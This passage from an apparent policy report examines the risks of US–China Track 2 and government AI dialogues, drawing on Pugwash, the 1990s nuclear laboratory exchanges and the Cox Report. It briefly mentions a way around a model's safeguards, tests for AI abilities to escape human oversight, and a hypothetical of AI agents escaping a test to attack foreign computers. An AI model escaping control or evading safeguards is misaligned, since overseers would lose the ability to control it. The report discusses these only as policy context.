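Hawks also often justify their suspicion of all Chinese participants by citing Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work. The law removes a protection that an American professor would have. If the intelligence services asked a Chinese researcher what he had heard in Singapore, he would find it very hard to refuse, even if he was not a spy and had sincerely gone there to discuss safety. The law probably adds little, though, since people in a one-party state were unlikely to refuse before 2017 either.

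The claim that Chinese participants serve their state is therefore true in a limited sense. Americans should expect that anything they tell a Chinese participant may reach Beijing, and that the participant won't contradict official policy in front of witnesses. They have much less reason to think that Beijing dictates everything Chinese participants say, or that these participants are faking their fear of dangerous AI.

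### Whether disguise makes the unofficial channel worse

Hawks who accept government talks don't mind that an official Chinese delegation serves the state completely. Their objection to unofficial talks must therefore be that these hide the participants' ties to the state, or that they let the Chinese state reach people it would not otherwise meet.

Hiding a government connection matters if it makes Americans less guarded. Someone who believes he is talking to a fellow researcher may share a worry about an unreleased model that he would never mention to a diplomat. If anyone in Singapore was hiding such a connection, it didn't work for long. Anthropic refused the request, and American officials assumed that it came from Beijing. But a patient series of questions about how Anthropic tests its models would be much harder to spot than a blunt request for a famous model.

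At some unofficial meetings, the state's involvement is obvious. In August 2026 the Communist Party's International Department, which handles the party's foreign relations, co-hosted a Track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing with the Asia Society, an American non-profit. About 40 people attended, including Chinese officials, academics and American business figures, according to *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (Feng, 2026), a report in the state-owned Global Times. The head of the department gave a speech. An American who attended could hardly mistake this for a meeting of independent scholars. The concern that other meetings hide the state's involvement is a reason to find out who is coming and tell the American participants. The organiser of a closed meeting can do this as easily as a government can.

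The second objection is harder to answer. In official talks, a Chinese diplomat who wanted Mythos would have to ask the US government, which could consider what the model might be used for and reply for the country. In Singapore, the request went straight to Anthropic, whose employees had to decide on the spot how to respond. The National Security Council considered the request alarming and seems to have learned of it only afterwards.

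The Chinese state has other ways to reach American companies, however, including letters, trade delegations and conversations with staff at commercial conferences. Ending Track 2 would close only one route, and perhaps the one where Americans are most alert to politics. Requiring participants to report such approaches promptly would address the problem more directly and give Washington useful intelligence about the next request.

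### What a conversation can give away

People can learn about a model without asking for access to it. Guest and Williams, in their brief for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, show how easily a participant in a dialogue can disclose a country's AI abilities by accident. If a participant mentions that a company has begun testing its models for help with a particular weapon, the listener could infer that its newest model can provide such help. If a developer suddenly tightens its security, a rival may guess that it has built something worth protecting. The risks that a group of experts chooses to stress can also reveal what they have seen in private, or mislead a listener into thinking they have seen something.

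These inferences work best when the speaker is close to an unreleased system. An employee of a leading AI company who stresses AI-enabled cyberattacks may have watched a model carry one out, while a university professor who stresses them has probably been reading the news.

Discussing safety work can also give away know-how. Explaining how a developer audits a particular model could expose the model's design or training data, and details of how a company protects its weights could help someone steal them. Guest and Williams also cite interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as safety research that seems to have contributed to techniques for handling longer texts.

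Testing is the most awkward subject, because nearly everyone who supports dialogue wants to discuss it. In the May 2026 ChinaTalk podcast *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Sheehan acknowledged that learning to test for an ability might indirectly help someone build it. A developer can use a good set of test questions as a target and measure each new version against it. If the questions are about how to make a virus spread more easily, the answer key is dangerous even without a model.

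Sheehan still thinks that Americans can share fairly general information about testing. He says Chinese developers test far less for extreme risks than American ones do. They focus on complying with government rules, whereas American companies had few rules to follow and tested voluntarily. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, added that if China were nine months behind, one of its developers would have a model like Mythos in nine months. Americans would then benefit if that developer knew how to test what its model could do before releasing it.

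The ratings below show what a rival could learn from each topic. They are approximate and draw on Guest and Williams, Sheehan and Singer.

| Topic | What a rival could learn | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| When and how to report an AI incident | Little, if reports omit how the model works | Low |
| General standards for testing before release | Little beyond published practice | Low |
| What published safety research implies | Almost nothing new | Low |
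| Safety when many AI systems interact | Some details of particular systems | Low to moderate |
| Which dangers are most urgent | Possibly what unreleased models can do | Moderate |
| How a company audits a particular model | Its design or training data | High |
| How a company protects its weights | Ways to get around the protection | High |
| Prompts that extract dangerous answers | Ways to misuse a model | High |
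| Specialist biology or hacking data | Knowledge that makes a model more dangerous | High |

The subject alone doesn't determine the risk. Two people could discuss incident reporting without revealing anything, until one of them mentioned an undisclosed incident at his own company as an example. But Guest and Williams think participants can safely share even technical details of one kind of test, which checks for abilities that would help a badly behaved AI system escape human oversight. A rival government has little use for a system it can't control.

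They admit that their safer topics have a drawback. Conversations would often be more productive if participants could describe what they had seen in unreleased models, but that is the information that leaks. A meeting that sticks to published papers protects secrets well but may teach participants little they couldn't have read at home. They would benefit mainly by learning which papers the other side takes seriously.

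Bucknall, Siddiqui, Thurnherr and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider joint research, which goes further than conversation. They ask whether work in a given area would advance dangerous abilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. The last danger is not one of Guest and Williams's two. It could arise, for example, if a partner who helps to write shared software hides a weakness in it. The paper identifies two areas that may suit cooperation between rivals: research into ways of verifying that countries keep their agreements about AI, and shared protocols (common procedures for handling AI safely).

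Verification is an appealing choice because McGuire and other hawks complain that nobody can check China's promises. A method of checking is also of little use unless both countries trust it, so each has a reason to let the other examine how it works. Researchers can develop such a method without using it on anyone's secret models, but once governments start to use it, inspectors may need to see things that no Track 2 participant would discuss. Yoshua Bengio, one of the paper's authors, helped start the scientists' dialogues, so he has an interest in finding safe subjects for them. The paper is useful to a hawk for its criteria, which he can apply more strictly than its authors do.

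### The Chinese fear of leaks

Some Chinese experts also fear that joint testing could become a way to spy on Chinese AI companies, according to the Geopolitechs article, whose writer has taken part in Track 2 exchanges. They would probably find it unacceptable for foreigners to inspect a model's weights, code and training data. Testing a model only from the outside would expose less, but the results would be less conclusive.

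The author writes that American participants in those exchanges don't ask to share core models or sensitive technical details. They suggest cooperating on standards, risk frameworks and limits on what AI agents may do without permission. Chinese participants often prefer to discuss American chip restrictions, the registration of models with regulators and copyright in training data. The two sides therefore spend a lot of time on subjects that wouldn't help either of them build a better model.

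The information that participants reveal can favour the United States. Jack Shanahan told NPR that he had recently begun to hear Chinese participants say, "we know we're not at parity in some of these areas." If an American had said the same about his own country, hawks would have called it a damaging disclosure. Samm Sacks, who took part in several Track 2 meetings in China over the summer of 2026, told NPR that people there can discuss sensitive issues "more candidly" because they needn't reach a public consensus. Such meetings are held for this candour, but it also leads participants to reveal sensitive information.

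The United States still has more to lose from an equal exchange of technical details, because its leading models are better. An American who explains a training method may save a Chinese developer months of work and get nothing comparable in return. But China publishes less about its plans, so an American may learn more than he reveals in a frank conversation about intentions.

### What export rules already forbid

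American law limits what a private expert can tell a Chinese colleague, even at a meeting that no official attends. As well as goods, the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover technology, meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. A spoken explanation counts as a transfer. An American engineer would generally need a licence to describe an unpublished process for making advanced chips to a Chinese visitor, whether they met in Singapore or California. Lawyers call a transfer to a foreigner inside the United States a "deemed export". Separate rules for weapons bar nearly all sharing of military technical data with China.

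The regulations exempt information that anyone can obtain, such as published papers and talks at open conferences. They also exempt most basic research that scientists intend to publish. Much of what academics say at a scientist-led dialogue therefore falls outside the controls, as do most of the low-risk subjects that Guest and Williams recommend.

Whether Americans can legally share technology can depend as much on who receives it as on what it is. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that Americans may not supply with controlled technology without a licence, and for some of them the requirement extends to ordinary technology. In March 2025 the department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had helped host the scientists' dialogue in Beijing a year earlier. An American could still discuss published research with the academy's staff, but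 sending them unpublished code after the meeting could break the law, even if the code was meant to make AI safer.

The government went much further on June 12, 2026, two months after the Singapore meeting, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order applied "whether inside or outside the United States," according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). It even covered Anthropic's own foreign employees because of the way officials interpret the export rules, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for all customers.

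The order followed a warning from Amazon about a way around the model's safeguards, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considered a narrow problem. Two weeks after the order, the department relaxed it and let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). By mid-July, Seth (2026) described the curbs on foreign access as "brief" in *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep AI lead*. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Seth that the curbs had been meant to protect infrastructure. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) attributed the reversals partly to anxiety about China's access to the most advanced models and partly to uncertainty about what the technology could do.

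Bloomberg called the June order unprecedented, which suggests that the decision to refuse the Chinese request in April was mainly Anthropic's. So hawks have a point when they say the law had left an important choice to a private company. But the order also shows that the government can make that choice itself by regulating access to a model, without regulating who may attend a meeting.

Export law is less useful against careless remarks. If an Anthropic employee told a Chinese analyst that the company's next model was twice as good at hacking, he would reveal something Beijing wanted to know, but probably not the kind of technical information the regulations control. His employment contract would probably forbid the disclosure, and trade-secret law might too. A professor who had heard the same information from a friend at the company might have no obligation to keep it secret.

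Official delegations deal with this by agreeing beforehand on what they may disclose. Shanahan's group did part of this when it met Pentagon officials before going to Thailand. Scientists could ask for a similar briefing, though some would worry about looking like agents of their own government, which is how the hawks see Chinese scientists.

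## Earlier scientist exchanges on nuclear weapons

Congressional investigators have twice accused a rival power of exploiting meetings between scientists. In 1961 the staff of a Senate subcommittee said the Soviet Union was exploiting the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. In 1999 a House committee said China had gathered secrets about American warheads partly through contacts with the laboratories that designed them. By then the laboratory scientists had accepted government briefings before every trip, so their case also tests whether such supervision is enough to satisfy hawks.

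### The Pugwash conferences

The Pugwash conferences took their name from the village in Nova Scotia where the first one met in 1957. Scientists attended as individuals and could not commit their governments, so by today's labels Pugwash was a scientist-led dialogue. An international committee organised the meetings. At the 1963 conference in Dubrovnik, 64 people from 24 countries divided into five working groups, according to Pugwash (1963). Thirteen were American and eleven were Soviet.

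Cyrus Eaton, a rich industrialist who openly sympathised with Soviet policies, had paid for the early meetings. The organisers worried about how this looked. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), they raised most of the money for a meeting in Kitzbühel, Austria, from other donors. They accepted only secretarial help from Eaton for the next meeting, and declined even that for a conference in Moscow.

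This did not satisfy the staff of the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee, chaired by James Eastland of Mississippi. Their 139-page study, *Pugwash conferences* (1961), treated the meetings as part of Moscow's Cold War strategy. FAS reprinted all fifteen of its conclusions. The staff wrote that the Soviet Academy of Sciences, which was under Communist Party discipline, had chosen the Soviet delegates, and that some held high rank in the party or the military establishment. In the staff's view, the Soviet delegates therefore had more political and diplomatic experience than the Americans, who came "merely as individual scientists."

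The staff accused the Soviet delegates of pressing for unanimous statements and of trying to turn the meetings against American nuclear policy. They said Moscow had flattered some of the Americans with honours. They complained that Khrushchev had received the full proceedings while the American public had not.

Americans who attended the 2024 Geneva talks on AI also complained that they had brought technical experts but met diplomats. Those talks were official, so this kind of mismatch is not limited to private meetings.

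The staff's account of how Moscow picked its delegates is believable, but their case for harm is much weaker. Some of their conclusions describe what the Soviet delegates attempted, and others concern the conferences' sponsors, secrecy or press coverage, but none identifies an American nuclear policy that changed as a result. The staff even allowed that the pressure for unanimity might not have extended to the December 1960 conference, which took place in Moscow, where the hosts could have pushed hardest. The Senate Internal Security Subcommittee nevertheless returned to Soviet attempts at influence three years later, in *Pugwash Conferences Revisited* (1964).

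### Influence on Moscow

The Senate staff were interested in how Soviet delegates affected American opinion. Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist at Cornell University, looked at influence in the other direction. In *Unarmed forces* (1999), he argues that foreign scientists and their Soviet colleagues helped to change Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defence.

A review in Physics Today calls the argument powerful. On testing, Evangelista traces Khrushchev's changing approach up to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere. On missile defence, the argument is that a system for shooting down incoming missiles gives an opponent a reason to build more, to make up for those it expects to lose, even though the system looks harmless. As people on both sides came to understand this, they had grounds to limit defences as well as weapons, and the two governments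 did so in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

Some of the best evidence comes from the Soviet archives. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, a lecture by Evangelista (2023), quotes a draft report on fifteen years of Pugwash, prepared for the Academy's leadership in September 1972. The drafters traced six agreements to Pugwash proposals, including the 1963 test ban and the missile defence treaty. They valued the meetings because the participants knew the subject and could "unofficially inform those government bodies which deal with these problems".

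People who organise foreign trips have an incentive to tell their superiors that the trips were worthwhile, but this was an internal document, and the successes it lists were treaties that also bound the Soviet Union. Scientists may have helped to produce one of the six, the Biological Weapons Convention, but they could not make the Soviet Union comply with it, and a hawk could point out that the Soviets went on to violate it with a large secret programme.

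The draft report also confirms one of the Senate staff's points, that Soviet participants passed what they heard to the state. But Evangelista's argument depends on their doing so. He thinks Soviet leaders respected scientists enough to give them privileged access, whereas American scientists had to compete with many other groups for their government's attention.

It is still uncertain how much the scientists mattered. Evangelista also credits the cost of the arms race, the Soviet memory of the Second World War and the rough equality of the two arsenals. While writing *Unarmed Forces*, he told an interviewer that the Soviet archives contained less than one might hope, according to Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*. He has since written for ISSF, a forum for historians of international security, that newer research gives a much fuller account of the Soviet side than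 he could. The book's publisher acknowledges that many observers think the activists had negligible influence.

Evangelista also lists appeals to the other side's public and legislature among the scientists' strategies, which is closer to what the Senate staff feared. In April 1985 Jeremy Stone of FAS advised Soviet listeners in Moscow that if both countries began to cut their offensive weapons, "there would be no political support for Star Wars", President Reagan's planned shield against missiles. A hawk could fairly object to a private American explaining to the Soviets how to defeat an American weapons programme. But Stone's method required the Soviet Union to give up missiles of its own, which Reagan also wanted.

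### Weapons scientists in China

Unlike Pugwash, which brought together scientists with varied backgrounds, the exchange visits that began in the late 1970s were between American and Chinese laboratories that designed nuclear weapons. The fullest account is *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) by Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos National Laboratory from 1986 to 1997. Hecker took part in the exchanges and still thinks they were right.

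Americans gathered a good deal of intelligence through early exchanges, as some hawks now suspect Chinese scholars of doing at meetings. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur in 1982 as a private citizen. He walked through the tunnels, said he was interested in geology, and took home pieces of rock for his old laboratory to analyse. A group of five went in 1990, and Hecker writes that three of them were associated with American intelligence. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), what such visitors learned about the geology and depth of the tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely.

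The Chinese, for their part, asked Agnew for help with permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without a code. Like the request for Mythos in Singapore, this one concerned a technology with a plausible safety use and went to someone outside government. Agnew took it to Washington, where officials refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help. He thought the refusal very short-sighted. Locks on Chinese weapons would arguably have made Americans safer as well. By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues suspected that Russia might have supplied them instead.

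### The laboratory programme of the 1990s

The formal programme began in 1994. Prindle (1998), in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*, dates it to that July, when Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, wrote to the Energy Department asking it to set up contacts. Nancy Prindle managed the China work at Sandia, one of the three American laboratories involved. Hecker says that it "wasn't quite that simple", because scientists had built the relationship over more than a decade and he had already made a proposal to the Energy Department. Both agree that the government had to approve the programme. In January 1995 the American laboratory directors made a formal offer to the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads, and the academy accepted.

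Chinese scientists had their own reasons to keep officials out of scientific visits. Yang Fujia, the physicist who had arranged most of the early visits, advised Hecker in 1994 to come either as a scientist or as an official, with "no mixing". The academy's director could approve a scientific visit himself, but a visit by foreign officials needed permission from higher up.

Washington combined unofficial exchanges between scientists with official control. Prindle calls the programme "unofficial in nature" because no government officials took part in the exchanges, but says that it drew its authority from close government oversight in both countries. On the American side, a group chaired by the State Department, which also included the Defense Department and the White House, approved every topic in advance. Hecker found the process "stifling". He had hoped to begin with basic science and move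 on to the safety of nuclear weapons, but the State Department limited the agenda to arms control and the protection of nuclear material.

Marco Di Capua, a Lawrence Livermore physicist who worked on the programme, describes its security precautions in *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999). Counterintelligence staff checked the backgrounds of Chinese visitors, who could enter the director's office but no other area where classified work took place. They also briefed American scientists before trips to China and questioned them afterwards. In China, the Americans travelled as a group, brought their own interpreters and spoke English even if they knew Chinese. The programme was small, paying for the equivalent of at most two full-time scientists at each laboratory, and each country covered its own costs.

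Its main achievement was a demonstration near Beijing in July 1998 of how to guard and keep count of nuclear material. The American laboratories provided sensors, an alarm display and accounting software, while the Chinese provided the room, the nuclear material and the instruments to measure it. Scientists from both countries also wrote a bilingual guide to guarding and accounting for such material. Using these methods at other Chinese sites would make it harder for thieves and terrorists to get material for a bomb, and would not make China better at designing one.

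In August 1997, eighteen Chinese weapons scientists traveled 28 hours to attend a workshop on export controls, where American scientists explained how they helped their government decide which nuclear technologies to restrict. According to Prindle, a representative of the Chinese academy concluded that his government would have to listen to experts like him. The American embassy considered the workshop its only access to the military side of China's nuclear industry.

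Chinese scientists also worried about leaks. In 1996 the Americans proposed a joint study of vibrations from mining, which monitors might mistake for a nuclear test. The institute that had run China's tests declined because it feared the data would help outsiders work out how powerful its past explosions had been. This was a sensible precaution, given what the United States had learned from Agnew's rocks.

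Hawks who separate official from unofficial channels would have trouble classifying this programme. As at Pugwash, the scientists could not speak for the United States, but they discussed only what their government had authorised. That should have been acceptable to hawks who object mainly to freelance diplomacy, but those who fear what experts might let slip had more reason to worry than at any Pugwash conference, because these scientists knew how to design a warhead.

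### The Cox Report

In June 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles. In October it extended the inquiry to spying at the weapons laboratories, and in May 1999 it published a declassified version of its report. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, the committee concluded that China had stolen classified information about seven American warheads, including the W-88, a compact warhead that American submarines carry.

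Much of the public case relied on a secret Chinese document containing details of the W-88. An informant gave the document to the CIA in 1995. The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent the informant, though CIA analysts still believed the document contained real American design information.

The committee thought China used a "mosaic" method, in which many people each gather small pieces of information and analysts in China fit them together. It counted conversations with American laboratory scientists as one source. The argument is serious because these conversations could do damage together even if none of them broke a rule. It is also very hard to disprove, since any harmless remark could be one of the pieces.

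Four specialists assembled by Stanford University, including Johnston and Panofsky, answered the committee in December 1999. They accepted that China spies on the United States, but argued that the committee had not shown how much China learned from spying rather than from its own work or published sources, and had overstated how useful a stolen design would be. They thought it extremely unlikely that China could produce a new generation of warheads from stolen information without nuclear tests. They also pointed out that the committee was wrong to say the United States had never deployed a neutron bomb, since it had deployed three kinds.

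Di Capua denied that the two countries' weapons scientists had met without proper control, and said their discussions never came close to anything that would help China build weapons. He was defending his own programme, but the dates support him in part. The informant handed over the W-88 document in 1995, and the first joint workshops took place in 1996, so the workshops cannot have been its source, though the earlier visits could in principle have been. The committee also alleged a theft in the mid-1990s that it said it could not describe in public, so outsiders cannot assess the claim.

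Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist, disputed the committee's picture of a Chinese state in which a few party leaders direct everyone else. He wrote that scholars of Chinese policy find agencies that bargain and compete. Prindle likewise noticed three nuclear institutes in the programme competing for the leading role in arms control. Johnston's point weakens the assumption that every Chinese participant carries out a single plan. It does less to ease concerns about secrets, because an institute competing for money and influence might be especially eager to obtain useful information.

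A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah is a better guide than either side, because it reviewed the damage for the director of the CIA and had no programme to defend. The panel found that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage and that this had probably speeded up its weapons work. It thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It could not determine how much China owed to spying, contact with foreign scientists, publications or its own research, so its findings leave open whether the exchanges helped China's weapons work. Hecker notes that the panel also recommended a separate assessment of scientific contacts, including their possible value for nuclear safety.

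The committee had also asked for an assessment of risks and benefits. In *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, the Stanford physicist Wolfgang Panofsky complained that the committee had not attempted one itself. Panofsky was hardly neutral, having been prominent in the American branch of Pugwash. Cox's office published a reply to him by Nicholas Rostow, which the Project on Defense Alternatives lists alongside the Stanford assessment.

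The Chinese government called the charge of theft "an out-and-out lie" in a rebuttal reproduced by FAS (1999). It was especially offended by the suggestion that China could not have developed modern warheads with only 45 tests when the United States had needed more than a thousand.

### What ended and what survived

China pulled back first. In February 1999, after news of the committee's conclusions came out, Chinese institutes began to postpone joint work. A senior Chinese diplomat cancelled a visit to Sandia because he thought his presence would inflame feelings further. The Chinese government then cut off contact with the American laboratories for several years, while Congress and American agencies also strongly discouraged contact.

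In the same months, the government fired Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist at Los Alamos whom the FBI suspected of spying. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. He spent months in solitary confinement before pleading guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him. Hecker has no sympathy for the spying accusations but considers Lee's security breaches "egregious".

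An attempt to restart the programme in the 2000s failed over the wording of a letter. General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw Chinese weapons research, wanted Washington to state in writing that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the American weapons complex, could get the Bush administration to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) described an expert's plea to resume the less sensitive work. The exchanges between weapons laboratories have still not recovered.

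John Lewis, a Stanford political scientist, kept meeting Chinese weapons specialists privately throughout, as did a committee of the National Academy of Sciences. After Hecker moved to Stanford in 2005, he could discuss nuclear terrorism and North Korea with some of the people who were no longer allowed to work with Los Alamos. The government-approved programme was more fragile than these private meetings because politicians in both countries had to be willing to defend it. But Hecker cites a 2020 review by Brad Roberts of the Livermore laboratory, who found that unofficial nuclear dialogues had improved mutual understanding without producing lasting changes in policy.

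It is hard to say whether ending the laboratory programme made the United States safer. Hecker thinks ending it took away one of the few ways Americans could learn about China's weapons complex and slowed improvements in nuclear security there. Chinese weapons scientists also kept working with Russian ones, mostly on science relevant to weapons and rarely on the safety questions that interested the Americans. China now has perhaps 600 warheads.

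But some of Hecker's evidence supports the hawks. During his visit in October 1994, his hosts' organisation carried out a nuclear test that he learned about only later. One of those hosts, Hu Side, told him in 2004 that joint work in basic science would let China improve its research more cheaply. Hecker believes that the Chinese cared less about particular American secrets than about how Americans ran a great laboratory, and that they then imitated it. Guards and classification rules do little to prevent that kind of learning. A ban on exchanges would also do little, since Chinese students could pick up much of it at American universities.

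### How far the comparison with AI goes

Governments built nuclear warheads, and the Americans who knew how to design them worked under government security rules. Washington therefore knew roughly who held the secrets and could brief those people before they travelled. Private companies, by contrast, build the most advanced AI systems, and their employees can attend a dialogue without asking the government. To supervise them as closely, a government would first have to learn from the companies which information needed protecting.

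Nuclear scientists could also find a safe subject more easily. A scientist can explain how to count and guard plutonium without revealing how to make a bomb from it, whereas tests of what an AI model can do may help someone improve the model. But warhead secrets last much longer. The W-88 design was about thirty years old when the Cox committee reported and was still among the best in the world. With China only months behind in AI, a leaked training method might lose most of its value within a year, though it could matter a great deal until then.

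Evangelista doubts that the Soviet experience fully applies to China. Private contacts between Americans and Soviets were rare, which made the scientists' meetings special, but Americans and Chinese meet often. He also leaves open whether Chinese leaders listen to scientists as Soviet leaders did, or would follow their advice if the security services objected. AI experts such as Xue Lan and Zeng Yi do advise the Chinese state, but nobody outside it knows how much influence they have.

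AI company employees have commercial interests that weapons scientists did not. The Americans at the Beijing demonstration could not have sold China warheads, but an AI developer can sell access to its models, so its staff might see the Chinese participants as future customers.

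## The government AI dialogue of 2026

Government officials conducted the AI talks that the United States and China resumed in 2026. In the 1990s, American nuclear scientists had spoken with their Chinese colleagues, but Washington decided which subjects they could raise. By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents and, according to the American side, to keep humans involved in major military decisions, but they had published almost nothing about how either arrangement would work.

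### From Beijing to the White House

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May. On May 19 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the leaders had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The White House had not formally announced a dialogue, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told CNBC that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking." He wanted a protocol of best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard to put them up "when we are competing with each other."

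Officials held their first talks four months later, during trade negotiations. Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20. China Daily put AI in its headline but mentioned it in only one sentence of the report. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism". The two governments had already discussed AI outside that mechanism, in Geneva in 2024.

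After the New York meeting, Bessent said senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in November. According to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), he also said the two sides had agreed on an emergency hotline and wanted a common understanding of the main risks, including AI agents that escape their developers' control.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. Both governments announced a continuing AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, in nearly identical words (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House promised another exchange "by November", while the Chinese statement put it "in November". The White House also said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026),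 but the Chinese statement still called it AI.

The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), though analysts thought its working groups might stop disputes from escalating. The two governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications.

### What Shenzhen produced

In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent described his plans for the dialogue to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a non-profit that promotes contact between the two countries. He expected the governments to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command of them, according to Lawder and Freifeld's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that Americans "should harbor no illusions about the differences" between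 the countries. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), a summary of the text the Treasury released, lists the alert channel, which the presidents had agreed to more than six weeks earlier, among the things the two sides still expected to set up.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, for about an hour during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI, which he counted among the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. The first description of the agreement would cover a drone choosing a target,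 but the second might not, depending on what counts as major.

Either version covers far more than the 2024 statement in Lima, which concerned only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the Lima statement called for human "control", and Bessent spoke of involvement, which is weaker. If an officer approves a list of targets without time to check it, the officer is involved in the attack, even though the software has made most of the decisions.

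In 2024 both governments also published the same sentence. After Shenzhen, China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to coordinate, guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control (*Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь*, 2026). The report presents this as Xi's view, not as an agreement between the presidents, and doesn't mention military decisions. Bessent may still have described the conversation correctly. But as Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted, more than a week later neither government had explained how the arrangement would work.

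It is also unclear whether the promised November session took place. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited someone involved in the Chinese negotiations as saying that the September talks were short of time and that the two sides would take up specific problems in November. On November 24, five days after the presidents met, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the session as due that month. Officials may have held it in Shenzhen without announcing it, or they may have postponed it.

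Trade talks moved faster than the AI dialogue. The Board of Trade, which the presidents created to negotiate tariff cuts, held its first meeting by video on November 13, and its working group on agriculture was due to meet soon after, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen for the summit, told Ng that both sides might prefer to start with something easier than AI and chips.

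| Meeting | Reported by both governments | Reported by one government |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Talks on AI would follow | US: a protocol to keep models from non-state actors |
| New York, September | Officials discussed AI | US: a hotline and a November meeting in Shenzhen |
| Washington, September | A continuing dialogue, another exchange by or in November, and an alert channel | US: both sides would say "super intelligence" |
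| Shenzhen, November | Support for human control in general terms | US: humans must be involved in major military action |

### The alert channel

The alert channel is the most concrete result of the year's diplomacy, but nobody outside the two governments knows who will operate it. Public statements also leave out what a government should do after receiving an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Berkowitz found it equally unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. The channel differs from the Cold War "red telephone", to which some people have compared it, because everyone could recognise a nuclear attack, whereas an AI company might spend days working out whether its model had done something dangerous or merely odd.

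Yuyuan Tantian wanted the November session to answer several of these questions. Officials would first need a shared scale of risk, so that both sides meant the same thing by a "major" incident or a serious loss of control. They would then have to agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what would happen if one side didn't report an incident. The last question is the hardest, because a government that hides an incident also hides the evidence that it broke the agreement.

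Under the channel Bessent described, each country would warn the other about incidents involving its own models. Suppose an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and attacked computers in China, as agents did to the company Hugging Face. The company would probably notice first. It would have to tell the US government, which would have to decide the incident was serious and warn Beijing. Chinese officials would then have to believe the attack was an accident. In the Thailand group's role-play, nobody believed a similar explanation.

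Many Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download, which raises a different difficulty. A criminal in a third country could use one to cause an incident without the developer's knowledge, and Beijing could hardly report it promptly. The agreement would work better for closed models that a company runs on its own computers, as most of the leading American ones are.

Private experts could not run such a channel. A professor can call a colleague in Beijing but can't order a company to shut down a model or assure another state that an attack was unintended. This is one of the clearest cases for the hawks' argument about mandate. But their argument about leaks applies to the official channel too, because Beijing would learn from an alert what an American model can do. A warning that omits how the model works would reveal little, but it might be too vague to help anyone defend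 against the incident.

### Bessent's reason for talking

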